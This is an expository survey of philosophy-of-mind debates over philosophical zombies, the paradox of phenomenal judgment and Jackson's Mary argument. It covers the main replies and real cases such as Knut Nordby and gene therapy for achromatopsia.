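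Much of the brain's work involves states that carry information without being beliefs. According to Noam Chomsky, for example, people understand sentences using grammatical rules that most of them could not state. The steps the language system takes in applying these rules resemble inferences, but it makes no sense to ask whether they were reasonable, as it would if someone inferred from dark clouds that it will rain.

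One explanation of the difference is functional. Stephen Stich pointed out that beliefs combine freely with other beliefs, whereas the rules of grammar operate only inside the language system. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule *r* holds, Chomsky is mistaken, and *r* is in fact one of the rules in your language system. You won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, and that isn't irrational, but you would if you *believed* that *r* holds.

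Smithies tests this explanation by changing the example in two ways. In the first, you can consciously judge that *r* holds, but *r* never combines with your other beliefs, so you fail to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. You are then being irrational. In the second, *r* does combine with your other beliefs, but you are not disposed to judge consciously that it holds. You find yourself concluding that Chomsky is mistaken with no inclination to accept the premise, and drawing that conclusion seems irrational. Smithies infers that a state's role in reasoning depends on its link to conscious judgment, not on how freely it combines with other states.

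If he is right, a zombie has no beliefs. It still has states that represent its surroundings, like those that guide our hands. In one well-known illusion, a coin looks bigger or smaller than it is, but people who reach for it open their fingers to the right width. All of a zombie's representations would be like the ones that guide this reach, and nothing it did would count as reasoning well or badly.

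The weak point is the example in which you cannot consciously judge that *r* holds, because you also can't state the rule, look for counterexamples to it or weigh it against your evidence. A zombie has all of these functional abilities, so the example does not show whether you need the feeling or only the abilities. Smithies adds that a rational belief is one that would survive ideal reflection, that reflection can use only what introspection reaches, and that introspection reaches only conscious states and states defined by their connection to conscious states. A functionalist will reject the last step, because a zombie monitors and reports on its own states exactly as we do. Smithies argues against such functional substitutes in other papers, but the examples about *r* do not rule them out.

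### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

A problem remains however we use the word "belief", because the zombie's brain goes through the same steps as its twin's and leads it to say the same things, including "I am conscious, and no physical theory could explain the taste of this coffee." Chalmers uses *judgment* for the part of a belief that a person and their zombie twin share, so in his sense, unlike Smithies's, zombies make judgments, including the judgment that they have qualia.

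Since the zombie has no qualia, something else must explain its judgment that it has them, presumably its neurons. But the same neurons are doing the same things in its twin's head, and they explain the twin's judgment equally well. So it seems we can explain why people say and judge that they have qualia without mentioning qualia. This applies to everything philosophers have written on the subject, including the book in which Chalmers raised the problem. He calls it the *paradox of phenomenal judgment*. Ross (2013), in *Inconceivable Minds*, thinks it makes the zombie argument untenable.

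The paradox is closely connected with the *causal closure* of the physical world, the principle that every physical effect has a physical cause. Speaking is a physical event, in which nerves fire, muscles move and air moves as a result. If closure holds, each earlier step also has a physical cause. Suppose also that feelings are not physical, and that events do not regularly have two independent causes, each sufficient alone. Then feelings have no physical effects, which is Huxley's epiphenomenalism.

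Epiphenomenalists have an explanation of why it seems absurd that feelings have no effects. Kirk, in *Zapping the Zombies*, gives the example of someone who tastes two wines, prefers one and buys another bottle of it. It seems to the buyer that the taste led to the purchase. According to the epiphenomenalist, a brain process caused both, and the buyer, who knows nothing about the process, mistakes the taste for the cause. People make such mistakes about other things, so the explanation is coherent, but it is harder to extend to the buyer's knowledge of the taste.

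Dualists who think that feelings act on the brain avoid epiphenomenalism by denying causal closure, and they can still conceive of zombies if something else produces the effects that feelings have here. Sepetyi (2021), in *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide*, adds that if some physical events are matters of chance, there could be a world without feelings in which every particle moved just as it does here, by an extremely unlikely series of chance events. On these views, qualia help explain our judgments, and the paradox arises only in other worlds. But the views require a gap in the physical causes of behaviour, which appears to conflict with the empirical evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

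Russellian monists hope to avoid both problems. On their view, the inner nature of matter gives rise to feeling and is also involved whenever one physical thing affects another. Chalmers has some sympathy with this idea and has left open whether experience has effects. *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism* objects that a person's conscious experiences, as states of that person's mind, would still have no effects. The monist would have to explain how the taste of coffee as a whole, and not only the inner nature of each particle, affects what the drinker says.

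### Chalmers's reply

A critic may say that if epiphenomenalism is true, you can't know that you have feelings, because your brain would have led you to judge that you have them even if you didn't. In the same way, you can't learn the time from a stopped clock, even when it happens to be right.

Chalmers answers that this treats knowledge of our experiences like knowledge of the time, which depends on a reliable connection between a belief and a fact. Someone whose knowledge depends only on such a connection can't be certain of the fact, because for all they know the connection has failed. But he thinks we are certain that we are conscious, so this knowledge must have another basis.

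He calls that basis *acquaintance*. Anyone who has an experience already has an intimate relation to it, and the experience itself, rather than anything it causes, justifies their belief that they are having it. The zombie makes the same judgment without this justification.

Tim Bayne objects that acquaintance can't provide certainty either. A person may be acquainted with an experience and still describe it wrongly because they aren't paying attention. To be certain of their description, they would need to be certain that they were attending properly, and they can't be. Chalmers replies that this makes them uncertain only about how well justified their belief is, and doesn't introduce a possibility that the experience is missing.

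Chalmers also denies that a person and their zombie twin have the same beliefs about experience. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, starts from someone who looks at a red apple and thinks about how the colour looks. They might think of the look as the quality red things usually cause in people, or as "this quality", meaning whichever one they are attending to. Neither thought specifies what the quality is like. But they can also think of it *by* what it is like, using what Chalmers calls a *pure phenomenal concept*. The thought "this quality is *that* sort of quality", where "*that* sort of quality" expresses the pure concept, is then informative, much as "this shape is a circle" is.

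Chalmers argues that the experience is part of the pure concept. If a physical copy of someone looking at an apple had the experience that most people get from grass, the copy would form a different concept and so have a different belief. A zombie has no experience from which to form such a concept. The critic objected that you would have had the same belief without the feeling, but on Chalmers's account you would have had only the judgment that you share with your zombie.

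This reply gives up part of bifurcationism, since it makes our beliefs about feelings depend on the feelings themselves. Smithies notes that Chalmers had moved away from bifurcationism by 2003. The reply also leaves part of the paradox unsolved. Acquaintance may justify you in believing that you are conscious, but neither it nor the feeling itself helps explain why you *say* so. Balog (1999), in *Conceivability, Possibility, and the Mind-Body Problem*, objects that calling the relation "acquaintance" only names the mystery of how we know about feelings that have no effects. Chalmers can say that we are more certain of our own consciousness than of any theory of knowledge that conflicts with it. But a zombie would say the same, and nothing in its reasoning would reveal the mistake.

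### Kirk: could anyone attend to feelings that do nothing?

Kirk argues that epiphenomenal qualia are worse than useless. His target is a picture of human beings with four parts:

1. Every physical effect has a physical cause.
2. Special non-physical properties make us conscious.
3. Physical processes cause these properties, which have no physical effects.
4. We consist of nothing except our bodies and these properties.

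Kirk thinks anyone who finds zombies conceivable must also find this picture conceivable, because adding properties of this kind could turn a zombie world into a conscious one. So if the picture is incoherent, zombies are inconceivable.

On this picture, one quale can't affect another, because physical events fully cause every quale. But people attend to their experiences, compare them and remember them. To compare the smell of eucalyptus with the smell of mint, someone has to store information about one and retrieve it while attending to the other, and each of these steps is a change that causes further changes. Qualia that cause nothing can't do this, so the body must, since on this picture a person consists only of a body and its qualia.

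It is hard to explain how anything the body does could be about the qualia. Kirk imagines a zombie twin called Zob. The laws of nature in Zob's world change so that the visual processes in his brain produce moving coloured pictures on the soles of his feet. The pictures match his brain processes in every detail, but Zob never looks at his feet, and nothing in his brain responds to the pictures. Everyone will agree that he isn't attending to them or thinking about them.

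Now suppose that the change in the laws had given Zob qualia instead. His brain would cause the qualia, and they would match its processes, but the same is true of the pictures on his feet. Being non-physical does not by itself connect a thing to anyone's thoughts. Qualia are also invisible, which makes them even less accessible to Zob, since he could see the pictures by taking off his shoes. Kirk concludes that if epiphenomenalism is true, people have no more access to their own experiences than Zob has to the pictures.

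Howard Robinson suggested that an epiphenomenalist could answer this with a functionalist's theory of thought, on which a brain state can be about a pain if it leads to suitable behaviour and has the same cause as the pain, even though the pain does not act on it. But Zob's brain states also have the same cause as the pictures on his feet, and he isn't thinking about his feet. The epiphenomenalist needs to explain the difference. It is very plausible, as Sepetyi also thinks, that a thought about a particular real thing needs a causal link *from* that thing.

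Sepetyi's own answer is that Kirk assumes thinking is physical. A dualist who agrees with Descartes that a non-physical mind does the thinking need not accept this. In such a mind, pains could cause awareness of pain, and that awareness could cause memories, even if none of these caused bodily movement. A mind like this could be added to a zombie world without contradiction.

Kirk could insist on adding feelings that have no effects at all, even on one another. Sepetyi replies that the people in the resulting world wouldn't be able to think about their feelings. They would have states that seemed exactly like such thoughts but weren't about anything real. Similarly, someone who hallucinates a table may have an experience that feels the same as seeing one, but they aren't seeing a table, even if there happens to be one in that spot. So a dualist can accept that we could add such feelings to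 a zombie world but deny that the result would be people like us.

In a later version of the argument, Kirk objected that it makes no sense to have an experience without being in touch with it, and quoted Chalmers in support. Sepetyi thinks this helps the dualist. If an experience cannot conceivably occur without awareness of it, the experience does not cause that awareness, any more than a polygon's sides cause its angles. The two are inseparable aspects of one state, so even a feeling with no effects could come with awareness of itself. But the awareness must then be as non-physical as the feeling. The connection also holds only for the present moment, because remembering yesterday's toothache requires the toothache to have left some trace.

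Kirk's argument therefore works best against someone who believes both that feelings do nothing and that all thinking, including thinking about feelings, is physical. Someone who holds both views has no good account of how we remember feelings, and none of how we are aware of present feelings unless Robinson's suggestion can be repaired. Kirk's argument doesn't show that zombies are inconceivable. Dualists can escape it by holding that feelings act on the brain, or that at least our awareness of present feelings is non-physical. But if awareness of feelings is non-physical, a zombie lacks that awareness as well as the feelings, so it does not think everything that we think.

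### Balog's zombie philosopher

Balog accepts that zombies are conceivable and tries to turn them against the zombie argument. She starts from a version that she attributes to Chalmers and to Frank Jackson, the philosopher who devised the story of Mary:

1. If physicalism is true, every truth follows by reasoning alone from the complete physical description of the world.
2. There are truths about feeling.
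3. Truths about feeling do not follow in this way.
4. So physicalism is false.

If Jackson's argument is sound, there is a possible world that matches ours physically and contains nothing else. Jackson has a zombie twin there who defends the same argument in the same words. Everything in that world is physical, so physicalism is true there, and at least one of the zombie's premises must be false. Balog argues that if Jackson's premises were all true, the zombie's would be too, so Jackson's argument is unsound.

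Balog makes three assumptions to show that the zombie's premises would be true. One is that the zombie's words express thoughts, mostly the same ones as Jackson's. She argues that the zombie answers questions and passes on information, and that we can make sense of its actions only by taking it to have thoughts. So the first premise, which contains no words for feelings, means the same whether Jackson or the zombie says it. Words such as "pain" are the exception. Balog assumes that when the zombie uses them, they refer to some physical state that it is in, which makes the second premise true when the zombie says it. Finally, she assumes that what thinkers can work out by reasoning alone depends on how their concepts are connected with one another. The zombie's concept of pain is no more connected with physical or functional concepts than Jackson's is, so the third premise is also true. Balog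 rejects the first premise, and with it the inference from what we can conceive to what is possible.

She doesn't think that this establishes physicalism. If it works, it shows only that this way of refuting physicalism fails.

Chalmers rejects the assumption about "pain". He thinks that when a zombie says "I am conscious", it says something false, and that if two zombie philosophers disagreed about whether they had qualia, the one who denied it would surely be right. If so, the zombie's second premise is false and the parallel fails.

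Everyday uses of "pain" support Balog. When a zombie with its hand on a stove says "I'm in pain", the other zombies learn something that helps them treat the burn, and it seems harsh to insist that it told them nothing true. But if "pain" means only the state that results from injury and causes cries for help, then one could deduce from the physical facts that the zombie is in pain, and the third premise of the zombie's own argument is false. Balog needs the zombie's word to refer to a physical state without describing it in physical or functional terms. Type-B physicalists think our own phenomenal concepts work this way. Chalmers thinks our concepts contain the experience itself, and that a zombie has no experience for its concepts to contain. Balog's argument shows that type-B physicalists can consistently reject the zombie argument, but it gives dualists who share Chalmers's view of phenomenal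 concepts no reason to abandon that argument.

### Having an experience and knowing about it

Chalmers's replies depend on a close tie between an experience and our knowledge of it. In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) argues that nobody can describe this tie coherently. He distinguishes the *experiential state*, which is like something to be in, from the *cognitive state*, the person's awareness of the experiential state and knowledge of what it is like. He argues that we can't make sense of feeling, whether we take it to involve one of these states or both.

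Suppose that there are both an experiential state and a cognitive state of awareness, and that the awareness can be mistaken. Shabasson imagines a chamber that manipulates the brain of anyone inside it for ten minutes. On the first setting, the occupant is in agony but is aware of it as intense pleasure. On the second, the occupant is in bliss but is aware of it as agony. He bets that anyone who wanted a pleasant time would choose the first setting. If so, only the cognitive state matters to what the ten minutes are like.

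Suppose instead that there is only the cognitive state. That state is supposed to be awareness *of* something, but there is now nothing for it to be about. If we say that it is about itself and presents itself as painful, we have brought back a state that feels like something to be in.

A creature might instead have experiences but no awareness of them. Frankish calls this a *representational zombie*, and it could not notice, remember or care about its pains. Shabasson adapts another of Frankish's examples, in which a patient chooses between an anaesthetic that prevents pain and one that allows pain but prevents any awareness of it. The patient has no reason to prefer either, so pain without awareness seems not to be pain.

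The remaining option is that every experience comes with awareness that can't be mistaken. Shabasson argues that it would then be part of the nature of experience that anyone who has one knows it is an experience. A definition of experience would have to include this knowledge along with certain other properties, which would make the definition circular. It would be like defining a cow as an animal that Prince Charles knows to be a cow, when we can't find out whether he knows this without first finding out whether the animal is a cow. Shabasson concludes that the idea of feeling is incoherent and that illusionism is probably true.

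The objection about circular definitions is the one that matters most to Chalmers, who holds that an experience can't occur without some awareness of it. But a definition need not include every feature that a thing must have. Every triangle with three equal sides must have three equal angles, and we can still define it by its sides alone. A realist about feeling can likewise define an experience as a state that is like something to be in, which is how Shabasson himself introduced the term, and add that such states always come with awareness. Shabasson would answer that awareness is too central to be left out of the definition, but the necessary connection alone does not make the definition circular.

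The inversion chamber is more effective, but the story is ambiguous. If the awareness that presents agony as pleasure feels pleasant, that awareness is itself an experience, and the occupant has chosen a pleasant one. If it is only a false belief and the agony still hurts as much as ever, it is far from obvious that anyone would choose that setting.

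## Mary, the colour scientist who has never seen colour

Unlike a zombie, which has no feelings, Mary lacks only the experience of colour. She tastes her food, gets headaches and sees in shades of grey. The puzzle about her is whether someone could know every physical fact about a feeling and still not know how it feels, whereas the puzzle about the zombie was whether a creature without feelings could think about them.

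In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) wanted an argument against physicalism that would persuade people who did not already share his view. He thought the zombie argument would not, because some people sincerely deny that a physical copy of a person could lack consciousness. Kirk, who had relied on this possibility, had already begun to doubt it. Jackson expected far fewer people to deny that Mary learns something when she first sees colour.

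### The argument and its premises

Jackson starts with a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups by colour, though they look much the same colour to everyone else. If we shuffle the tomatoes while he is blindfolded and let him try again, he makes the same two groups. He says that he sees two colours, as different as yellow and blue, and tests show that his eyes separate wavelengths that ours do not. We could learn everything about Fred's eyes, brain and behaviour and still wonder what the extra colour looks like. If surgeons then learned to give other people eyes like his, the patients would expect to find out.

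The story of Mary illustrates the same point with ordinary colours. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She knows which wavelengths from a clear sky reach the retina, and how the nervous system then makes the throat and lungs produce the words "The sky is blue". One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

The idea is older than Mary. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel who knew everything about the structure of ammonia but could not predict its smell. A physicalist can reply that the archangel could predict the smell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* points out that this reply is harder to make about Mary, because anyone who says she knew all along what red looks like must explain why she seems to find out on the day she leaves.

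Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, states the argument in this form:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Her knowledge of other people is still incomplete at that point, since she finds out something more about them when she gets out.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical story leaves out.

It matters that Mary learns something about other people. A physicalist can agree that she learns facts about her own experience of red, because there were none to know until she saw red. But the people she studied had been seeing red all along, and when she sees the tomato, she realises that their experiences had a feature that was obvious to them and hidden from her.

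Jackson also says that Mary's powers of imagination don't matter, because if physicalism is true, she should already know what red looks like and have no need to imagine it. However well she reasons, it still seems that when she sees the tomato, she won't say she could have worked out in her room what red looks like.

The second premise contains three claims, and the main replies each reject one of them:

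- **Mary learns something.** Dennett denies this.
- **What she learns is a fact.** Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis deny this and say that she gains abilities. Earl Conee denies it too, but says that she becomes acquainted with the look of red.
- **The fact is new to her.** Many type-B physicalists, including Brian Loar, say that she already knew it and now thinks of it in a new way.

A few philosophers reject the first premise instead, because they think some physical facts, such as facts about the inner nature of matter, can't be learned from lectures. This view fits Russellian monism, which Chalmers's final version of the zombie argument also doesn't rule out.

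Paul Churchland objects that the argument seems to refute dualism as well as physicalism. If a dualist lectured Mary about qualia over the black-and-white television, she would still learn something when she got out. Jackson replies that nobody needs a colour television to learn physics, but there is no reason to think that lectures could tell Mary everything about qualia. His reply works only if words, diagrams and equations can convey all the physical facts, which is why the first premise matters.

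### Dennett: Mary would not be surprised

In Dennett's version of the story, Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She complains that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. Dennett thinks we expect her to fall for the trick because we picture someone who knows a great deal about colour, when the story requires someone who knows everything physical about it. She would know exactly what effects a blue object has on a nervous system like hers, and could recognise them.

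Dennett says that his ending and Jackson's are both little fantasies with the same status, and he doesn't claim that his proves anything. Chalmers thinks the banana misses the point. Even if Mary can use her knowledge of the brain to tell that the banana is blue, that shows only that she could already recognise blue things, not that she knew how blue looked before she saw one.

In *What RoboMary Knows*, Dennett tries to meet this complaint. RoboMary is a robot of a model that normally has colour vision, but her cameras are black and white. She first writes software that uses her knowledge of the model to colour in her cameras' pictures. That looks like cheating, since she has given herself the experience, so Dennett locks her colour system. RoboMary then builds a model of herself without the lock, works out what state it would enter on seeing a ripe tomato, and adjusts the rest of her own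 system until she is in an equivalent state. When she finally sees a tomato, nothing about it surprises her.

However, RoboMary has still *changed* herself. If a surgeon planted a false memory of red in Mary's brain, she might know what red is like without having seen it, as Jackson now accepts. But the surgery would not show that she could have deduced this from physics. For Dennett's argument to work, getting into the right state by reasoning about what that state is must amount to working out what red is like. *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005) argues that his case depends on the more basic claim that there is "no fact of the matter" about the nature of a person's experience. Someone who thinks there is such a fact can agree that RoboMary ends up in the state Dennett describes, and still ask whether she deduced how red looks or only arranged to find out.

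### Nemirow and Lewis: Mary gains only abilities

A person can read every book about swimming and still be unable to swim. Lewis (1988) argues in *What Experience Teaches* that knowing what an experience is like is also a matter of ability, namely being able to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. On this view, Mary gains these abilities when she sees red, but she had not missed any fact about other people.

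In *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, Schwarz warns that Lewis uses "information" in a special sense when he denies that Mary gains any. Lewis thought that new information rules out a possibility that was open before, and that learning what an experience is like doesn't seem to do this.

Jackson agrees that Mary gains abilities but doubts that this is all she gains. Suppose she once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. After seeing the tomato, she says that she now knows more about other people's experiences. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from one case, before deciding that she does know. Her abilities stayed the same throughout, so she must have been wondering whether she had learned a fact about other people. *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument* (Raymont, 1999) also defends Jackson against this reply.

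Lewis could answer that Mary is only wondering whether other people are in the same kind of state as she is, which a physicalist can count as an ordinary physical question. *What Mary Couldn't Know* (Nida-Rümelin 1995) challenges him further by splitting Mary's release into two steps.

Her character Marianna has also grown up without colour. For an experiment, she agrees to stay indoors while decorators fill her house with artificial objects of every colour. Nobody tells her the names of the colours, and she sees no leaves, tomatoes or sky. Then the experimenters show her a red, a green, a blue and a yellow slide and ask which colour normally sighted people see when they look at the sky. Marianna has heard how beautiful the summer sky is, so she points to the red slide, which she finds the most beautiful.

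In one sense, Marianna still believes the sky looks blue. People have told her so, she trusts them, and she would contradict anyone who said it looked red. In another sense, she believes it looks red, because she would picture a red sky if she tried to imagine what other people see. Nida-Rümelin calls this second kind of belief *phenomenal*. Marianna doesn't find out that her phenomenal belief was false until she goes outside.

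Marianna already has the abilities Lewis describes while she is looking at the slides, since she can recognise, remember and imagine red and blue. But she has a false belief about what other people see, and abilities can't be true or false. Her case is also a reply to Lewis's point about possibilities. After seeing the slides, she can consider four hypotheses about the sky that she couldn't have considered before, and seeing the sky lets her rule out three of them. These two steps are harder to notice in Jackson's story because Mary sees red and, at the same moment, learns that it is the colour of red things.

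Nida-Rümelin argues that Marianna learns more than which objects to point at or which word goes with which colour. The argument relies on a hypothesis from the genetics of colour blindness, that a few people's red and green receptors contain each other's pigments. Grass would look to them as tomatoes look to everyone else, and they would call it green. If Marianna were one of these people and didn't know it, she would express her belief that the sky looks red by pointing at something green. So her belief about the sky isn't a readiness to point at certain objects.

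Marianna's case shows that Mary gains more than abilities, but not that the extra knowledge is about something non-physical. If Marianna knew all of Mary's neuroscience, she would already know which brain state the sky produces in other people. She would not know that the blue slide puts *her* in that state, though she could find out with a brain scanner. A physicalist can therefore say that Marianna has two ways of thinking about one state and needs to discover that both refer to it.

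Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson also object to Lewis's reply, arguing that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, to know how to imagine red is to know, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to imagine red. Sassarini (2025), in *Is the Knowledge Argument a Frege Puzzle?*, replies that Mary may already have known this fact in her room, since she knew which brain processes produce an image of red. On this account, she lacked a practical way of thinking of those processes.

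### Conee: Mary becomes acquainted with red

Someone can read everything about Venice and still not know the city until they go there. Conee thinks Mary's release is like a first visit. She already knew all the facts about the look of red, and now she knows the look itself, by being directly aware of it. Chalmers used this idea of direct awareness, called acquaintance, to explain how we can be certain of our own feelings if they are not physical, while Conee uses it to explain how Mary can make progress even if feelings are physical.

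The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a dilemma for the reply that Mary becomes acquainted with red but learns no new facts. If "becoming acquainted with red" just means having an experience of red, the reply is trivial, since everyone agrees that Mary has a new experience. If it means gaining a kind of knowledge, we need a reason to think this knowledge includes no facts. A visitor to Venice usually learns some facts, such as how the canals smell.

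Sassarini adds that German and Italian have one verb for knowing a fact and another for knowing a person or place, and that both languages use the verb for facts to say that someone knows what it is like to see red. This is weak evidence, because the grammar of a language could mislead its speakers about what kind of knowledge they have. Marianna's case is a better objection. After seeing the slides, she is as well acquainted with blue as anyone, but she still doesn't know that the sky looks that way.

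### An old fact in a new way

Many physicalists think that when Mary first sees red, she gains only a new way of thinking about experiences she could already think about scientifically. They compare her to someone who knew a lot about the evening star but had not connected it with the morning star, before astronomers found out that both were the planet Venus.

Sassarini divides the story into three stages. In her room, Mary knows that a physical property she calls "ph-red" is how red things look to people. Later she sees something red without anyone telling her what colour it is, and she calls the way it looks "wow". Finally someone tells her that wow is ph-red. If physicalism is true, "wow" and "ph-red" name one property, just as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", old names for the evening star and the morning star, both name Venus.

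Philosophers of language disagree about whether a person who comes to accept that Hesperus is Phosphorus learns something, and the same question arises about Mary. Some, following Gottlob Frege, say the person comes to know a new proposition, even though it describes an old fact. Others say the proposition is also old, but that we can truthfully say the person knows it only once they think of it in the relevant way. Still others say the person knew it all along, however odd that sounds. Sassarini thinks physicalists can say any of these things about Mary, and that our feeling that she learns something has no special connection with consciousness.

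One objection to the comparison is that people who learned that Hesperus is Phosphorus also made an ordinary discovery, that the brightest planet in the evening is the brightest planet in the morning, and this might have been false. It is hard to find a similar discovery for Mary, because how red feels is not a feature that an experience of red might have lacked. Sassarini suggests that Mary learns, for example, that the experience she had when she left the room is the kind people have when they see the colour they call "red". This might also have been false, but it seems very little to learn compared with finding out what red is like.

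Sassarini answers that ordinary discoveries of this kind can teach just as little. Someone who overhears a conversation may learn only that the person called "James" is also called "Jimmy". That is true, but the difficulty remains, because Mary's knowledge seems rich and the physicalist has to explain her case. If her new way of thinking presents red through some further feature, the physicalist must say whether she knew about that feature in her room. If she did, she should have been able to make the connection there. If she didn't, physics seems to have left it out. The physicalist can say instead that the new concept picks out the property directly, without any further feature, but then has to explain why Mary seems to learn so much. Theories of phenomenal concepts take on this task, trying to explain the gap by the special way people think about their feelings.

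Jackson objected to this reply. Like Chalmers, he thinks that a perfect reasoner could deduce the facts about water from the whole physical story, and that this seems impossible only when we know just part of that story. Mary knows the whole story, so if physicalism is true, she should be able to deduce how red looks without needing to discover that two of her concepts refer to the same thing.

### Why Jackson changed his mind

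By the late 1990s, Jackson had become a physicalist. He still thought physicalism implies that Mary could deduce how red looks, but he now believed that she could.

Jackson had always accepted that qualia, if they are not physical, have no effects on the physical world, including on what he wrote about them. In his 1982 paper he defended this by comparing a pain and the cry that follows it to two images in a film, a fist moving and then a head jerking back. The first image seems to cause the second, but the projector produces both. In *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, he calls this defence a "triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense".

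Jackson turns this doubt into an argument in *Postscript on Qualia*. We remember what red looks like because seeing it left a trace in us. So something causes Mary to come to know what red is like, and Jackson thinks that cause is entirely physical. He adds that, as a rule of thumb, we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best account of their causes requires. If physical causes fully explain Mary's new opinion about experience, she has no reason to think it is about anything non-physical.

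This is close to the paradox of phenomenal judgment, but Jackson and Chalmers draw opposite conclusions. Chalmers thinks that our knowledge of our feelings doesn't depend on what caused our beliefs about them, so he would reject the rule in this case. A dualist who thinks that feelings act on the brain would say that Mary's new opinion does have a non-physical cause. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest against his own former view, that feelings have no physical effects.

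He still had to explain why almost everyone thinks that Mary learns something. He argued that seeing red is a *representation*, a state that presents things as being a certain way. It gives Mary information about complicated relations and functions. Such information usually takes a lot of effort to gather. For example, researchers have to combine evidence from many sources to find out whether a drug slows a disease. Seeing a colour is quick and easy, like seeing that something is round, so it seems to reveal a simple property that the object has in itself. Physics includes no such property, so Mary thinks she has found something that physics left out.

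On this view, we should ask only how Mary's experience presents the tomato, not where the redness she has come across is. Jackson told the interviewer that he alternates between two answers. On some days he thinks her experience presents the tomato as strikingly like blood, unlike the sky and so on, and that these are physical facts she already knew. On other days he thinks it presents the tomato as having a property that nothing has, so colour is an illusion, though a very useful one.

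The interviewer was not entirely persuaded, and asked what a pang of regret is supposed to represent. Red raises a similar worry. Mary could have listed in her room the facts that tomatoes are like blood and unlike the sky, but the list wouldn't seem to tell her how any of them looks. Jackson says this is because she gets the information in an unusual way when she sees colours. He also came to agree with Lewis and Nemirow that what she gains is an ability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as puzzling, because he could simply have said that she learns nothing.

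### What the story assumes about thinking and feeling

For the argument to work, Mary must be able to know every physical fact and do all her reasoning without the feel of red, and knowing those facts must not provide it. This is a much weaker separatism than the zombie argument uses, because it doesn't require two physically identical people who feel different things. Mary has other feelings, and her brain differs physically from the brains of people who have seen red.

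A physicalist can accept that much. Many facts about Mary's body, such as how fit she is, also don't follow from how much she knows. The dispute begins with Jackson's further claim that she was ignorant of a *truth*. If thinking a certain thought about red requires having seen red, Mary couldn't have that thought in her room, and a type-B physicalist will say that this limit explains her ignorance. Philip Goff's and Bradford Saad's versions of Mary also raise the question of whether thinking has a feel of its own.

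Ross (2017), in *Destabilizing the knowledge argument and modal argument*, argues that dualists can't separate thinking from feeling as sharply as they do and still rely on Mary's surprise. Ross starts from Chalmers's own views that physical events have purely physical causes and that judging something to be red is a matter of how the mind processes information. If a person can tell one shade of red from the next, their zombie twin can too, so the ability must depend on a difference between two cognitive states and not on a difference in feeling.

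Mary knows about all these states and which shade produces each. Ross also supposes that she draws every conclusion that follows from what she knows, and that she can detect the smallest difference between her own cognitive states by attending to them. Ross calls her "Highly Attuned". When this Mary sees a tomato, she enters the state that red things produce, notices that she is in it and immediately identifies the colour as red, without surprise.

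According to Ross, we find it obvious that Mary learns something only because we assume she won't be able to tell which colour she is looking at. Highly Attuned Mary can tell. If a dualist still insists that she learns something, they are relying on the intuition that physics leaves something out, which the knowledge argument was meant to support.

Ross thinks this weakens the zombie argument too. Its defenders have to show that anti-zombies, purely physical copies of us that feel everything we feel, are inconceivable. Chalmers relied partly on Mary to show this, because if she can't deduce how red looks, physical facts don't seem to be enough for feeling. But someone who conceives of Highly Attuned Mary seems to conceive of a person who learned everything there is to know about colour from physical facts. If so, physicalism is conceivable in the strong sense that Chalmers requires for zombies,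 and his principle would make both zombies and anti-zombies possible, which is a contradiction. Ross concludes that the two arguments, which were supposed to support each other, expose each other's weaknesses.

Ross grants that someone could identify red on sight and still learn something new, and claims only that dualists now have to show that Mary does. They can fairly answer that Highly Attuned Mary recognises red when she is already seeing it, which doesn't show that she knew the day before how it would look. If Marianna were Highly Attuned, she would pick the right slide, which would remove the second step of her progress but not the first, from never having seen blue to having seen it. Ross's argument is stronger against Jackson's evidence. Jackson says that Mary will not react to the tomato with "ho, hum". But if thinking and feeling are as independent as Chalmers supposes, a being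 that thought like Mary and felt nothing would react in the same way, so her excitement is no evidence that she has learned about a feeling.

### Real people who have learned about colour without seeing it

Nobody knows all the physical facts about colour vision, so nobody can carry out Mary's experiment. But some people have learned a great deal about colours they couldn't see, and a few of them have later seen something new.

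The Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby was born with achromatopsia. His retinas had working rods but no working cones, so he saw only lighter and darker shades. In *Vision in a Complete Achromat* (1990), he wrote that he had thoroughly learned the physics of colour and the physiology of the receptors, but that none of this helped him understand what colours are really like.

Nordby is the closest real counterpart to Mary, and he describes his ignorance just as Jackson would expect. But Dennett replied that we shouldn't judge what complete knowledge would do from what a lot of knowledge does, and Nordby's knowledge was incomplete. Nordby also could not have done what RoboMary does, because no amount of study would have let him put his own brain into the state that red produces.

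Gene therapy has given a few people with achromatopsia something like Mary's release. *Seeing Color Following Gene Augmentation Therapy in Achromatopsia* (McKyton et al., 2023) describes four patients, each treated in one eye. They didn't report a dramatic change, and standard clinical tests found no colour vision. But they consistently said that red objects on a dark background looked different from before. In specially designed tests, they could detect a coloured stimulus with the treated eye but not the other. They were slow to find it among other items, which suggests that it didn't stand out for them as colours do for most people.

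These patients learned that red things look different, but their experience seems to have been faint and unlike ordinary colour vision. Jackson assumes that Mary's eyes and brain will work normally after a lifetime without colour, and these cases suggest that a real Mary might see very little colour at first. This doesn't count against his argument, because he could have stipulated that Mary's brain is normal and that she lacks colour experience only because of where she has lived. The cases don't support his argument either, since the patients weren't experts who had tried to work out beforehand how red would look.

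Five people with normal colour vision have come closer to the position of Fred's surgical patients. The eye has three kinds of cone, and any light that stimulates the middle kind normally also stimulates at least one of the others. Fong and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Color via Stimulation of Individual Photoreceptors at Population Scale*, mapped the cones in a small patch of each person's retina and aimed tiny doses of laser light mainly at the middle kind. The participants reported a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen, which the researchers named "olo". The participants had to add white to it before it matched the purest natural light.

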